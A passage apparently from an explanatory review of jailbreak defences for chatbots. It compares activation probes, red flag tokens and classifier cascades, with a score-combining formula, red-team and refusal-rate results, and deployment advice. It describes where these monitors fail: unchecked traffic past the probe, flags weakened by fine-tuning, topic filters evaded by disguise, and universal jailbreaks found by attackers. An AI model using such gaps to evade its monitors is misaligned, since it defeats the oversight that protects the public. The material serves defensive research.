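Each label covers a whole conversation, so if a harmful reply opens with an innocent paragraph, ordinary training would push the probe to score that paragraph as harmful too. The weighting addresses this problem. If the averaged score is −4 in the opening and +4 at the dangerous part, the dangerous part gets almost 3,000 times as much weight. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets the largest weight and therefore a heavy penalty.

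Red flag training has the same problem, because its loss rewards the flag equally at every position from the minimum offset to the inserted token. A developer could try applying the same weighting to this loss, which might keep the flag probability low until the reply turns harmful.

#### Combining the scores

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The software then combines the two raw scores:

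$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe gives 4 and the classifier gives −2, the final score is 1.3. With a threshold of zero, the system would stop this exchange even though the classifier alone would have allowed it. The combined score can therefore catch some harmful exchanges that the classifier misses, which a rule requiring both to flag the exchange can't do. The classifier still doesn't check exchanges that the probe doesn't pass on.

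On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than two separate classifiers did, and averaging their scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. Both were trained on the same kind of data, so sharing data doesn't remove all the benefit of a second detector. But agreement here was measured by the rank correlation of their scores, which includes attacks that both caught, while the earlier calculation requires the correlation of their misses.

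This indirectly supports the claim about the red flag token, which also draws on the answering model's internal state. However, the token is predicted from only the final hidden state, while the probe uses every layer. Training the model to produce the flag might move the missing information into the final layer, but nobody has tested replacing the probe with a flag.

#### What the tests found

| System | Computation relative to the earlier classifiers | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Refusals on production traffic |
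|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two models | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The final system used about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, since newer models and more efficient software also contributed.

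Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% refusal rate on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. They contrast it with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported in 2025. In their own comparison, however, the earlier design's rate was only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed but did not lower refusals. It also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which could inconvenience chemists and biologists.

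An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's. Red-teamers found one such attack in an estimated 1,736 hours, after 30 hours of work. Nobody found a jailbreak that got answers that detailed to all eight questions.

The table doesn't firmly establish that the final system is the most robust. At the earlier classifiers' rate, 198,000 queries would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The difference between the final system and the cascade of two models could easily be due to chance. That cascade also withstood its bounty programme, but expert attackers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks using automated tools and much effort.

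OpenAI also uses a two-stage design, according to Cunningham and colleagues. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns a sensitive topic, such as biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines the content flagged by the first. A topic filter sends many harmless biology questions to the second stage, but an attacker has to disguise the subject itself to evade the filter. Anthropic's first stage looks for jailbreak attempts instead. Neither company's first stage is a token that developers have trained the chatbot to emit.

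### Which combination to use

A provider that hosts a model and can retrain it should probably begin with a probe followed by a guard, since a probe leaves the chatbot unchanged. It can then train a red flag token on the same data and switch to the token if it catches more attacks while sending the same share of traffic to the guard. The token is also worth trying if the provider wants the model to reflect after a flag. For the most dangerous subjects, the provider may prefer to pay to run the guard on every reply and stop the reply if either detector flags it. Xhonneux and colleagues advise against relying on the flag as the only safeguard in critical uses of very capable models.

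A provider that hosts a model it can't retrain, perhaps because a licence forbids changes, can't add the token, but it can still use a probe if its software exposes the hidden states. A company that rents a model through an API usually sees only text, so it needs a separate guard. It could put a small guard in front of a large one, but the small guard would have to process all the text, which would limit the saving.

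In a fine-tuning service, the guard should check every reply, because a customer's training can weaken the flag. In a cascade, where the guard checks only flagged replies, it would never see the harmful replies that a weakened flag missed. The provider can still add the flag module as a second detector.

A developer who releases open weights can also publish a guard or a flag module for companies that want to host the model responsibly, but neither will restrain people who run the model privately. If a capability is too dangerous to give them, the developer has to remove it before release or keep the weights private.
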